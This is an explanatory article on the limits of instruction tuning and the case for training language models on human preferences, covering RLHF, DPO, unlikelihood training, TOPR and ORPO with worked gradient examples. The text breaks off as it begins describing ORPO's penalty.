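# Why Instruction Tuning Is Not Enough: The Gaps That Led to Training on Human Preferences

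## How instruction tuning works and what a preference signal adds

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers turn a language model into an assistant like ChatGPT in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. Most developers then add a stage based on preferences, in which people, or other models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

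That last stage is expensive and hard to run, but researchers usually give three reasons why showing the model good answers is not enough. Examples of good answers do not show which answers are bad. Each example shows only one of many answers that would have done as well. And imitation does not teach a model when to admit that it lacks the knowledge to answer. All three are claims about what the training objective rewards, so we need to write out the objectives first.

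### Pretraining

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network produces one raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the total is fixed, training that raises one token's probability must lower that of others.

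The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are hard to work with, so pretraining instead minimises the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

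The same loss has a second reading, which goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of how much more probable $P$ made each one than $Q$ did, on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result, so it is not quite a distance. Say $P$ splits evenly between two answers while $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is 0.37. As the probability $Q$ gives the second answer approaches zero, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ grows without limit, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ never passes 0.69. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024)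 shows that pretraining minimises the KL divergence from the distribution of the training texts to that of the model. This divergence differs from the loss above only by the entropy of the texts, which does not depend on the model.

A pretrained model, or base model, is good at continuing text, but a continuation doesn't always answer the request. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce a failure from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences," and the model's output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a sensible continuation, since similar exercises often follow one another on a page, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

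### Training on demonstrations

Instruction tuning changes the data and leaves the loss alone. A training pair consists of an instruction $x$ and a demonstration $y$, the answer that the model should reproduce. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. The loss for one pair is

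$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the demonstration's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The sum usually runs over the answer only, and Bunescu, in *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, accordingly describes the objective as predicting the next answer token. The instruction is context.

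Suppose the demonstration for the moon prompt begins "Some people went", and the model gives "Some" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "people" 0.1 after "Some", and "went" 0.2 after "Some people". The three words add 3.9, 2.3 and 1.6 to the loss. A training step raises these probabilities and, through the softmax, lowers those of the alternatives at each position. After training on enough pairs, the model answers the moon prompt instead of continuing it, and also gets better at following instructions that were not in the data.

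During instruction tuning, the model learns to predict each word of a demonstration from the words before it, never from words the model wrote itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. Once the agent strays into a situation that the expert's record does not cover, its errors can compound.

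### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference data records a judge's choice between two or more answers that a model wrote to the same prompt. Bunescu's slides show two openings for the moon prompt, "Some people went" and "In 1969, Apollo 11". Both could lead to true and fluent answers. A judge thinking of a six-year-old would probably prefer the first, which makes it the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the judge only needs an opinion about the result and does not need to know how to produce a good answer.

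Preference pairs can convey more than the judge intended. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen answer quotes a public-health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That is surely the right choice for this prompt, but the pair is also one example against admitting ignorance.

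*Post-training* (Yang, 2026), a set of slides for Stanford's course on natural language processing, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten: people's ratings are noisy and badly calibrated. One summary of an earthquake report might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2 from different raters, whereas judgments about which of two summaries is better tend to be more stable. Even so, the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To collect more comparisons at once, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

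Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a single hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is a softmax over the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95.

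Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the preference pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Disagreement among the labelers left little room for higher accuracy.

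Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core problem as being unable to write down a loss function for what people want, so preference data serves as a proxy. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of humour, where people can recognise a funny reply but find it very hard to state the criteria for one. They describe instruction tuning as copying behaviour that people approve of, and preference training as trying to recover the aim behind that behaviour. Preference training assumes, they note, that this aim can be expressed as a numerical score and that a neural network can approximate that score.

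### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. The steps are to draw a prompt, let the model write an answer, score the answer, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels attached to them. The objective is

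$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model where training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

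Yang explains in *Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty for diverging from the reference model, the model can drift towards gibberish that happens to get a high score from the reward model. The reward model is reliable only on text somewhat like its training data. The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. This objective averages over the model's own answers, so the penalty is large for writing what the reference model would almost never write, and fairly small for giving up some of what it would. Instruction tuning puts the data on the left of the divergence and averages over the demonstrations, so the penalty is large for giving any of them no probability.

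In Yang's exact solution to this objective, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the instruction-tuned model gives the "Some people went" answer probability 0.3, the "In 1969, Apollo 11" answer 0.6, and an answer with the facts wrong 0.1, and that the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −2. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.57, 0.42 and 0.01, so the child-friendly answer is now more likely than the encyclopaedic one and the false answer is very unlikely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer gets nearly all the probability. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows what the preference signal can do and how much its effect depends on $\beta$.

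Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling. It raises the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

Jiang and colleagues, following earlier work, rewrite the gradient of the instruction-tuning loss as a reinforcement learning gradient with an unusual reward. An answer that matches the demonstration word for word gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and any other answer gets zero, whether it is a good paraphrase or a dangerous falsehood.

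### Goldberg's ranking of the arguments

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had been puzzled for some time about why learning from demonstrations was not enough. He considered three arguments and found some stronger than others.

The first argument is that a message can be phrased in many ways, but instruction tuning penalises the model for departing from the demonstrator's phrasing, even when its own is equally valid. For example, the human answer to the moon prompt in Yang's slides opens with a giant rocket ship blasting off from Earth. A model inclined to start that way would incur a high loss on a demonstration that begins "Some people went". Goldberg found this argument intuitive but not persuasive, because supervised training seems to work very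 well anyway and reinforcement learning is difficult. Yang gives it more weight. The Stanford list starts with the obvious drawback that demonstrations are expensive to collect, then gives two subtler problems, the first of which is that open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer.

Goldberg found the argument from negative feedback more persuasive. Demonstrations show the model only correct answers, whereas a scorer can also mark an answer wrong. He argued from learning theory that this makes a learner much harder to mislead. He called this the first "convincing" justification he had come up with, and the quotation marks are his.

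The second, related problem on the Stanford list is that the language-modelling loss treats all token-level mistakes alike, although some are much worse than others. In Yang's example, "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" changes little, but replacing it with "musical" makes the sentence false. If the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that word is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "adventure" or "musical".

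There is some evidence that this loss does not always track human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, yet further passes improved both the reward-model scores and the human ratings. These improvements still came from training on the same loss, so the finding is a weaker point against supervised training than it may seem.

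Goldberg was convinced by an argument he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, that demonstrations containing facts the model lacks train it to make things up. He applies this to questions that the model must answer from what it learned in training, where one wants either a true answer or an admission of ignorance. He does not apply it to creative writing or to requests about a supplied text, such as a summary. The Stanford list does not include a corresponding argument.

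For these questions, Goldberg held that reinforcement learning is necessary, and that this argument "provably holds" while the other two rest on hypotheses. This seems too strong, because the essay contains no proof or experiment, and its crucial step, that training on an unfamiliar fact leads to a general habit of making things up, is also a hypothesis about how models generalise. He also conceded that reinforcement learning does not make abstention easy, since the scorer cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it.

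One reader commented on Goldberg's essay that the InstructGPT results contradict it, because the supervised models hallucinated less than the RLHF ones. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The objection is a reasonable response to a confident claim, but it doesn't address Goldberg's argument. Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations on closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, and Goldberg expected supervised training to do well on such tasks.

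Goldberg's conclusion is also broader than the phrase "reinforcement learning" suggests, because he uses it for any method with an external scoring function. He is arguing for feedback in general rather than a particular algorithm, and the feedback need not come from humans. He ends by proposing that a second model score each generated answer by comparing it with a human-written one. Another reader asked whether a supervised loss on preferences would work instead, and DPO, published later in 2023, is roughly that. DPO fits Goldberg's definition only loosely, because he describes a model that learns from feedback on its own answers, while the answer pairs used for DPO may come from a different model.

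## Why demonstrations cannot tell a model what is wrong

Goldberg's argument from negative feedback rests on the claim that supervised training gives a model only positive feedback. Others put this more strongly. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, write that supervised models "never encounter negative examples", and Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, write that the instruction-tuning loss gives "no direct penalty" to tokens outside the answer. Taken literally, the *ORPO* claim is wrong, because the loss pushes down every token that the demonstrator did not write. But it cannot push a token down harder for being bad.

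### The gradient at one word

Suppose that at some position in a demonstration the demonstrator wrote token $k$. The loss there is $-\log p_k$, and writing out the softmax gives

$$L = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The term $-z_k$ involves only the score of the demonstrated token, and its derivative is −1. The logarithm involves every score in the vocabulary, and its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. So

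$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token.

Training moves each score against its gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, the demonstrated token's score rises by $\eta(1-p_k)$, and every other token's score falls by $\eta p_i$. The other scores fall because their tokens are in the denominator of the softmax. Hong and colleagues base their claim on $y_i$ being zero for those tokens, which removes them from the loss as they write it but not from the denominator.

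Suppose a demonstration begins "The film was great" and the model has only three candidates for the word after "was". The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 1, much larger than in practice, to make the effect visible.

| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| great (demonstrated) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 |
| excellent | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
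| terrible | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The step pushes "excellent" down harder than "terrible" only because the model gave "excellent" more probability to begin with. Before the step, "excellent" was 1.5 times as likely as "terrible", and afterwards it is about 1.36 times as likely, so a distinction the model had right is now slightly weaker. If the model had started with 0.3 on "terrible" and 0.2 on "excellent", the step would have pushed "terrible" down harder. The formula uses only the probabilities and the identity of the demonstrated word, not what the words mean. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the loss as disregarding plausible alternatives to the observed answer, but here the loss goes further and penalizes "excellent" more than "terrible".

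*SRFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after fine-tuning. Supervised tuning changed the token probabilities throughout the answers, while reinforcement learning changed only a small share of them. The paper describes supervised tuning as raising the target tokens and lowering all others in the vocabulary. A training step always pushes the scores in these directions, and the probabilities usually, but not always, move the same way. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated word a probability of 0.05, a second word 0.9, and a third 0.05. After the same training step, the third word has a probability of about 0.09. Its score fell slightly, but its probability rose because the second word's score fell much more. So a demonstration can make a bad word more likely even though the word does not appear in it.

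This analysis assumes a single demonstration. If many people had completed the same sentence, and a share $q_i$ of them had written token $i$, the average gradient would be $p_i - q_i$. Training would then lower the probability of "terrible" whenever it exceeded the share of people who wrote that word, and would leave the probability of "excellent" unchanged once it matched the share who wrote that. Demonstrations therefore do carry information about what is wrong, because they can show which answers people could have given but never did. But revealing those answers takes many demonstrations of the same prompt, and an instruction dataset usually has one. With only one, $q$ is zero for both "excellent" and "terrible", so the model has to rely on similar prompts elsewhere in the data or on what it learned in pretraining to tell them apart.

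### Whole answers and the model's own samples

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the total for all the others. Yin and colleagues note that if the loss on a demonstration reached zero, the model would give that answer a probability of one and every bad answer a probability of zero. But every other good answer would also have a probability of zero, and the result is guaranteed only for prompts in the training set.

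One way to try to push a model harder away from its own mistakes is to have it answer each prompt, then train it to make that answer less likely and the demonstration more likely. SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), works roughly like this. It treats the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one, without anyone judging the model's answer.

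Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in a simplified version of SPIN the additional push does nothing on average. Their Theorem 2.4 states that the expected gradient is exactly that of ordinary supervised tuning. The proof depends on what happens when one averages the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

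Differentiating the log of an answer's probability divides by that probability, which cancels the probability that the model writes the answer. This leaves the gradient of the total probability over all answers, which is zero because the total is always one.

The film example shows the same cancellation in numbers. Suppose the model samples a word and training pushes down whichever word comes up. One time in five the word is "terrible", and its score falls by 0.8. The other four times, pushing down a different word raises the score of "terrible" by 0.2. Over five draws the changes add up to zero, and the same is true for "great" and "excellent".

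Now suppose a judge scores each sampled word, giving "terrible" a reward of −1 and the others a reward of 0. Averaged over the model's samples, the changes in score become +0.10 for "great", +0.06 for "excellent" and −0.16 for "terrible". In this example, no amount of training on "great" alone would raise "excellent" while lowering "terrible". The samples come from the same model as before, so the difference is entirely due to the judge.

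This makes "negative feedback" a slightly misleading name for what demonstrations lack. Bad answers need lower rewards than good ones, but those rewards don't have to be below zero. A constant reward has no effect on average, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the expected update. The reward in Jiang and colleagues' version of the supervised gradient doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers other than the demonstration.

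Theorem 2.4 is narrower than this general point. It assumes that the loss is linear, so that every sample gets a push of the same strength, and that the samples come from the current model. SPIN usually uses a logistic loss, as DPO does. The strength of the push then depends on how far training has already separated the two answers, so the pushes need not cancel, and SPIN can behave differently from supervised tuning. Even so, the only evidence SPIN uses that a particular answer is bad is that the model wrote it and the demonstrator did not.

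### How training on good answers raises bad ones

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chosen and rejected assistant replies. They trained on the chosen replies only, but the rejected replies also became more likely, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones. This pilot study motivated ORPO, a method that adds a penalty on rejected answers to supervised tuning.

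Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the probability of rejected replies to the absence of a penalty on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient on the scores pushes down everything outside the demonstration. If rejected replies still became more likely, something must have raised their probability by more than the loss lowered it. The word-level examples above leave this effect out because they treat each score as a number that training can adjust independently. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so changing the parameters for one answer changes the scores of others.

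Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this dependence. They ask how one training step on an example $u$ changes the model's predictions on another example $o$, and for small steps they split the change into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o,u)\; \mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient $p - y$ from above, which drives the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two examples are to the network, meaning how much a parameter change that affects the scores on one also affects the scores on the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability and keeps the total probability at one. For instance, training a small image classifier on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of "4" that it assigns to an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

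An answer that is not in the training data therefore becomes more likely because of its similarity to the demonstration, and less likely because the total probability is fixed. The upward effect is strongest early in training, when the model still gives the demonstration a low probability and $p-y$ is large. As the model learns the demonstration, this effect weakens, and the downward effect should outweigh it.

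To test this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, using HH-RLHF and another preference dataset, UltraFeedback. As in the ORPO pilot, they trained only on the chosen answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled various kinds of other answers, and after every 25 updates they measured the average log-probability the model gave each kind.

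The chosen answers rose throughout, from about −130 to −90. A rise of 40 on this scale makes an answer more than $10^{17}$ times as likely, although the model is still very unlikely to produce it word for word. The rejected answers rose a little at first and then fell, as did ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answers and randomly generated English sentences unrelated to the prompt. Scrambled text, such as the words of the chosen answer in random order, started very low and only fell, perhaps because it has too little in common with the demonstrations for training on them to make it more likely.

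The initial rise fits the ORPO result. Hong and colleagues may have seen only the early part of the curve, since they used one of the same datasets and a model almost as large as the smallest one here. The later fall happens because the model concentrates on the demonstrations. It does not show that the model has learned what was wrong with the rejected answers, since the rephrasings also become less likely, and many of those are presumably as good as the originals.

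Answers to other questions in the training set followed a different pattern. Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of the chosen answer to one training prompt as a response to another. This probability rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct answer. For chosen answers from the test set, which are similar text that the model never trained on, the probability rose and then fell, as it did for the other responses. The steady rise therefore seems to come from training on the answer itself, even though it was paired with a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that supervised tuning could strengthen some hallucinations in this way, with the model using phrases or facts from the answer to question B when it responds to question A. They call this explanation hypothetical, and their experiment does not confirm it, because they measured the probabilities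 of prepared answers and did not count how often the models made such mistakes.

Similarity in this sense need not match a human reader's idea of it. The models that Ren and Sutherland tested treated all of ChatGPT's text as broadly similar, whatever its topic. If style matters this much, a rejected answer in the same helpful tone as the chosen one could get much of the benefit, even if it was rejected for a false statement in the middle.

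I would expect no reader to object to the idea that similar answers rise together, but the measurement behind it has a weakness.

Computing $\mathcal{K}$ directly for a language model is too expensive, so Ren and Sutherland estimate a lower bound on it from the changes in probability that they observe. This makes it partly circular to say that an answer became more probable because it was similar. The scrambled text is better evidence, because they could predict its decline without measuring any similarity. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) adds another test of this kind. Chosen answers from the test set should resemble the demonstrations more than random English sentences do, and their probability did tend to start falling later. Ren found consistent trends in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, but the curves may look different in models hundreds of times larger.

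Yin and colleagues repeated the tracking on programming tasks with three code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the chosen answers again became more likely throughout supervised tuning. They argue that supervised tuning is enough when an objective check can show that the demonstrated answer is as good as any other, as with a program that passes all its tests. This seems reasonable, since a model that mostly produces such an answer loses little by rarely producing the alternatives. They expect preference training to help with goals such as efficiency, where a better program than the demonstrated one may exist.

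### What a learner can infer from positive examples

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold made an argument from learning theory that does not depend on gradients. He asked when a learner can identify a language, meaning any set of strings, from examples of it. The learner knows which languages are possible. A teacher picks one and lists its members in any order, eventually including every one. After each example, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct language and never changes its guess again.

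Suppose a learner must identify a set from examples, and the set is either the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, for some $n$, or all positive whole numbers. A teacher can repeat 1 until the learner guesses "only 1", then repeat 2 until it guesses "1 to 2", and so on. A learner that never makes one of these guesses fails when that guess is correct. If the learner makes them all, the teacher will list every positive whole number, but the learner will never settle on that set. The learner could instead guess "all positive whole numbers" from the start, but if the true set stops at 7, every example will fit that guess and the learner will never discover its mistake.

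One negative example solves this. Once told that 8 is not in the set, the learner can rule out "all numbers" and guess that the set ends at the largest number it has seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives Gold's general result. If a collection contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify every language in it from positive examples alone, but a learner with both positive and negative examples can. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed exactly when positive examples are enough. Each language in the collection must have a finite set of members that no smaller language in the collection fully contains, so seeing those members rules out the smaller languages. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even simple collections don't meet this condition.

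If the set represents the acceptable answers to a prompt, a learner that guesses too large a set is a model that also accepts bad answers, and more demonstrations will not correct it. Goldberg considers a careless or hostile demonstrator who misleads the learner by withholding important examples. Goldberg's setting is harsher than Gold's, where the teacher can delay an example but must eventually give it.

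Goldberg's remedy is to let the learner ask whether its own hypothesis is correct. Angluin studied two kinds of query like this. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set, and the teacher confirms it or gives a counterexample. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a single item belongs to the set. Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with both kinds of query can efficiently identify any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. The regular languages include all the finite ones and many infinite ones, so by Gold's result no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone.

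RLHF gives a model less than this. The reward model's score is something like the reply to a membership query, but no teacher inspects everything the model might write and returns a counterexample. Finding a rare error with membership queries can be slow. If the only unacceptable answer is one particular string of twenty letters, a learner that tries strings at random will almost certainly never find it. Goldberg also assumes that the teacher answers truthfully, whereas human labelers often disagree with one another.

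The case against demonstrations is also weaker for a language model than for Gold's learner, because a language model only has to produce acceptable answers, not identify the full set of them. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that this is a much easier task. For any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner given only positive examples can reach a point after which everything new it produces belongs to the true language. It can do this by being cautious. If the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, a learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24 without knowing which set is the true one. But this caution limits coverage, because the learner will not produce 13 even if the true set is all whole numbers. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) reports later work showing that, in general, a learner of this kind cannot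 both avoid errors and cover the whole language.

Demonstrators also don't choose examples to mislead the learner, as Gold's adversary can. If someone draws numbers at random from a set and the first thousand are all 7 or below, you can reasonably conclude that the set stops at 7, although no one has said so. This is the $p_i - q_i$ effect again, and it still requires many examples from the same set. Before instruction tuning, the model has also been trained on many reviews, corrections and arguments in which people say that something is wrong. The demonstrations may only need to show which of its existing behaviours people want.

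The worst-case theorems show that judgements of bad answers can supply information that positive examples lack, but they do not predict how badly an instruction-tuned model will do without those judgements. Pretraining probably teaches the model enough to avoid obvious errors. The lack of negative examples should matter most for errors that closely resemble good answers, because training on demonstrations also makes those errors more likely, at least at first, and the model may have no other way to distinguish them from good answers.

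## Training methods that use rejected answers

The simplest way to handle bad answers is to discard them. The developer has the model write several answers to each prompt, uses a judge to select the good ones, and runs ordinary supervised tuning on them as demonstrations. The model learns nothing directly from the judge's assessment of the discarded answers.

### Filtering

Several methods for teaching models to reason, such as STaR and ReST, follow this pattern, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out. If $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answers and $T^+$ is the set of good ones, training maximises

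$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\in T^+} \mu(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so this objective has a ceiling and training is stable.

Discarding the rejected answers wastes the computing time spent generating them, and hard problems may have few or no good answers to keep. The objective also keeps the model close to $\mu$, because it only trains the model to reproduce the better answers $\mu$ generated. To get much further, the developer has to stop and collect new answers.

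Le Roux and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by training only on correct solutions, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and a program checked the final answers. Tuning on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended at a substantially lower accuracy than a method that also made wrong solutions less likely. The extra gain came from problems that the model had seldom or never solved. When they varied the relative weight of correct and wrong solutions, accuracy peaked with correct solutions at only 10–20% of the weight and dropped markedly above 50%, whereas filtering out wrong solutions puts the weight at 100%. This ratio may not carry over to chat, where the judge is wrong far more often than a program comparing two numbers.

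Filtering out long solutions because their final answers are wrong can also discard useful reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used supervised tuning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long solutions whose final answers were all wrong. The model still beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and trailed a model tuned on correct solutions by only 5–10% across benchmarks. The wrong solutions included useful steps, such as checking earlier work or trying another approach.

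### Unlikelihood training

An older idea is to add a penalty for particular words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. Their loss at each position is

$$L = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c\in C} \log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next word and $C$ is a set of unwanted ones. The second term grows as the model gives an unwanted word more probability. No person chose the unwanted words. They were simply the words that had already occurred in the text, apart from the correct one.

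In the film example, "great", "excellent" and "terrible" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one supervised step changed their scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If "terrible" is on the unwanted list and $\alpha$ is 1, the changes become +0.625, −0.225 and −0.4. The step now lowers the score of "terrible" by twice as much and that of "excellent" by less, a distinction that a demonstration alone could not make.

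The penalty can also make irrelevant words more likely. With $\alpha = 1$, once the unwanted word has a probability above 0.5, the training step raises the scores of all other words, whether or not they make sense. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) attributes the weak results of this version partly to this effect. Welleck and colleagues got better results by letting the model write a passage and penalising the words in it that belonged to a repeated phrase. With both penalties, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 52% to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's 82% of the time.

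A judge's objection to an answer is usually harder to trace to particular words than repetition is. Applying the same loss to the whole answer doesn't work, because the gradient of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. A whole answer might have a probability of $10^{-50}$, which makes the gradient practically zero.

Dropping the multiplier and minimising $\log p$ directly causes the opposite problem, a push that never fades. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried this on summarisation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and one of the resulting summaries consists almost entirely of the word "when". Le Roux and colleagues explain that the method fails because $-\log \pi(y)$ has no upper limit, so training can keep improving its objective by making one wrong answer ever less likely, whatever this does to the rest of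 the model. In their run on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and by the end most of the output was degenerate.

### Answers labelled good or bad

The method that Le Roux and colleagues propose instead, TOPR, takes single answers with a label of +1 or −1. Good answers get the ordinary supervised update. For a bad answer, they multiply the downward push by

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)$$

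When the probability of a bad answer has fallen to a tenth of what it was when the model wrote it, TOPR pushes it down only a tenth as hard. This gives the objective an upper limit again while keeping the wrong answers in the data. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, training with TOPR almost doubled the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

Labels on single answers are easier to collect than pairs of answers, since a user can click thumbs-down without seeing an alternative. Hong and colleagues name two other preference methods, KTO and ULMA, that don't need pairs.

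Label-conditioned training keeps the usual supervised loss and puts the label in the prompt. The model trains on $-\log \pi(y \mid x, \text{label})$, with good answers after the label "good" and bad ones after "bad". In use, every prompt carries the label "good". Training cannot diverge, because every update is a supervised one, but the method relies on the network treating the two labels very differently. If it doesn't, the developer has trained it to produce bad answers. Some of this effect seems likely, since training on one text tends to raise the probability of similar texts, even under the other label.

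### ORPO's odds ratio

ORPO, which Hong and colleagues developed after their pilot study, takes preference pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer, and adds a penalty to the supervised loss:

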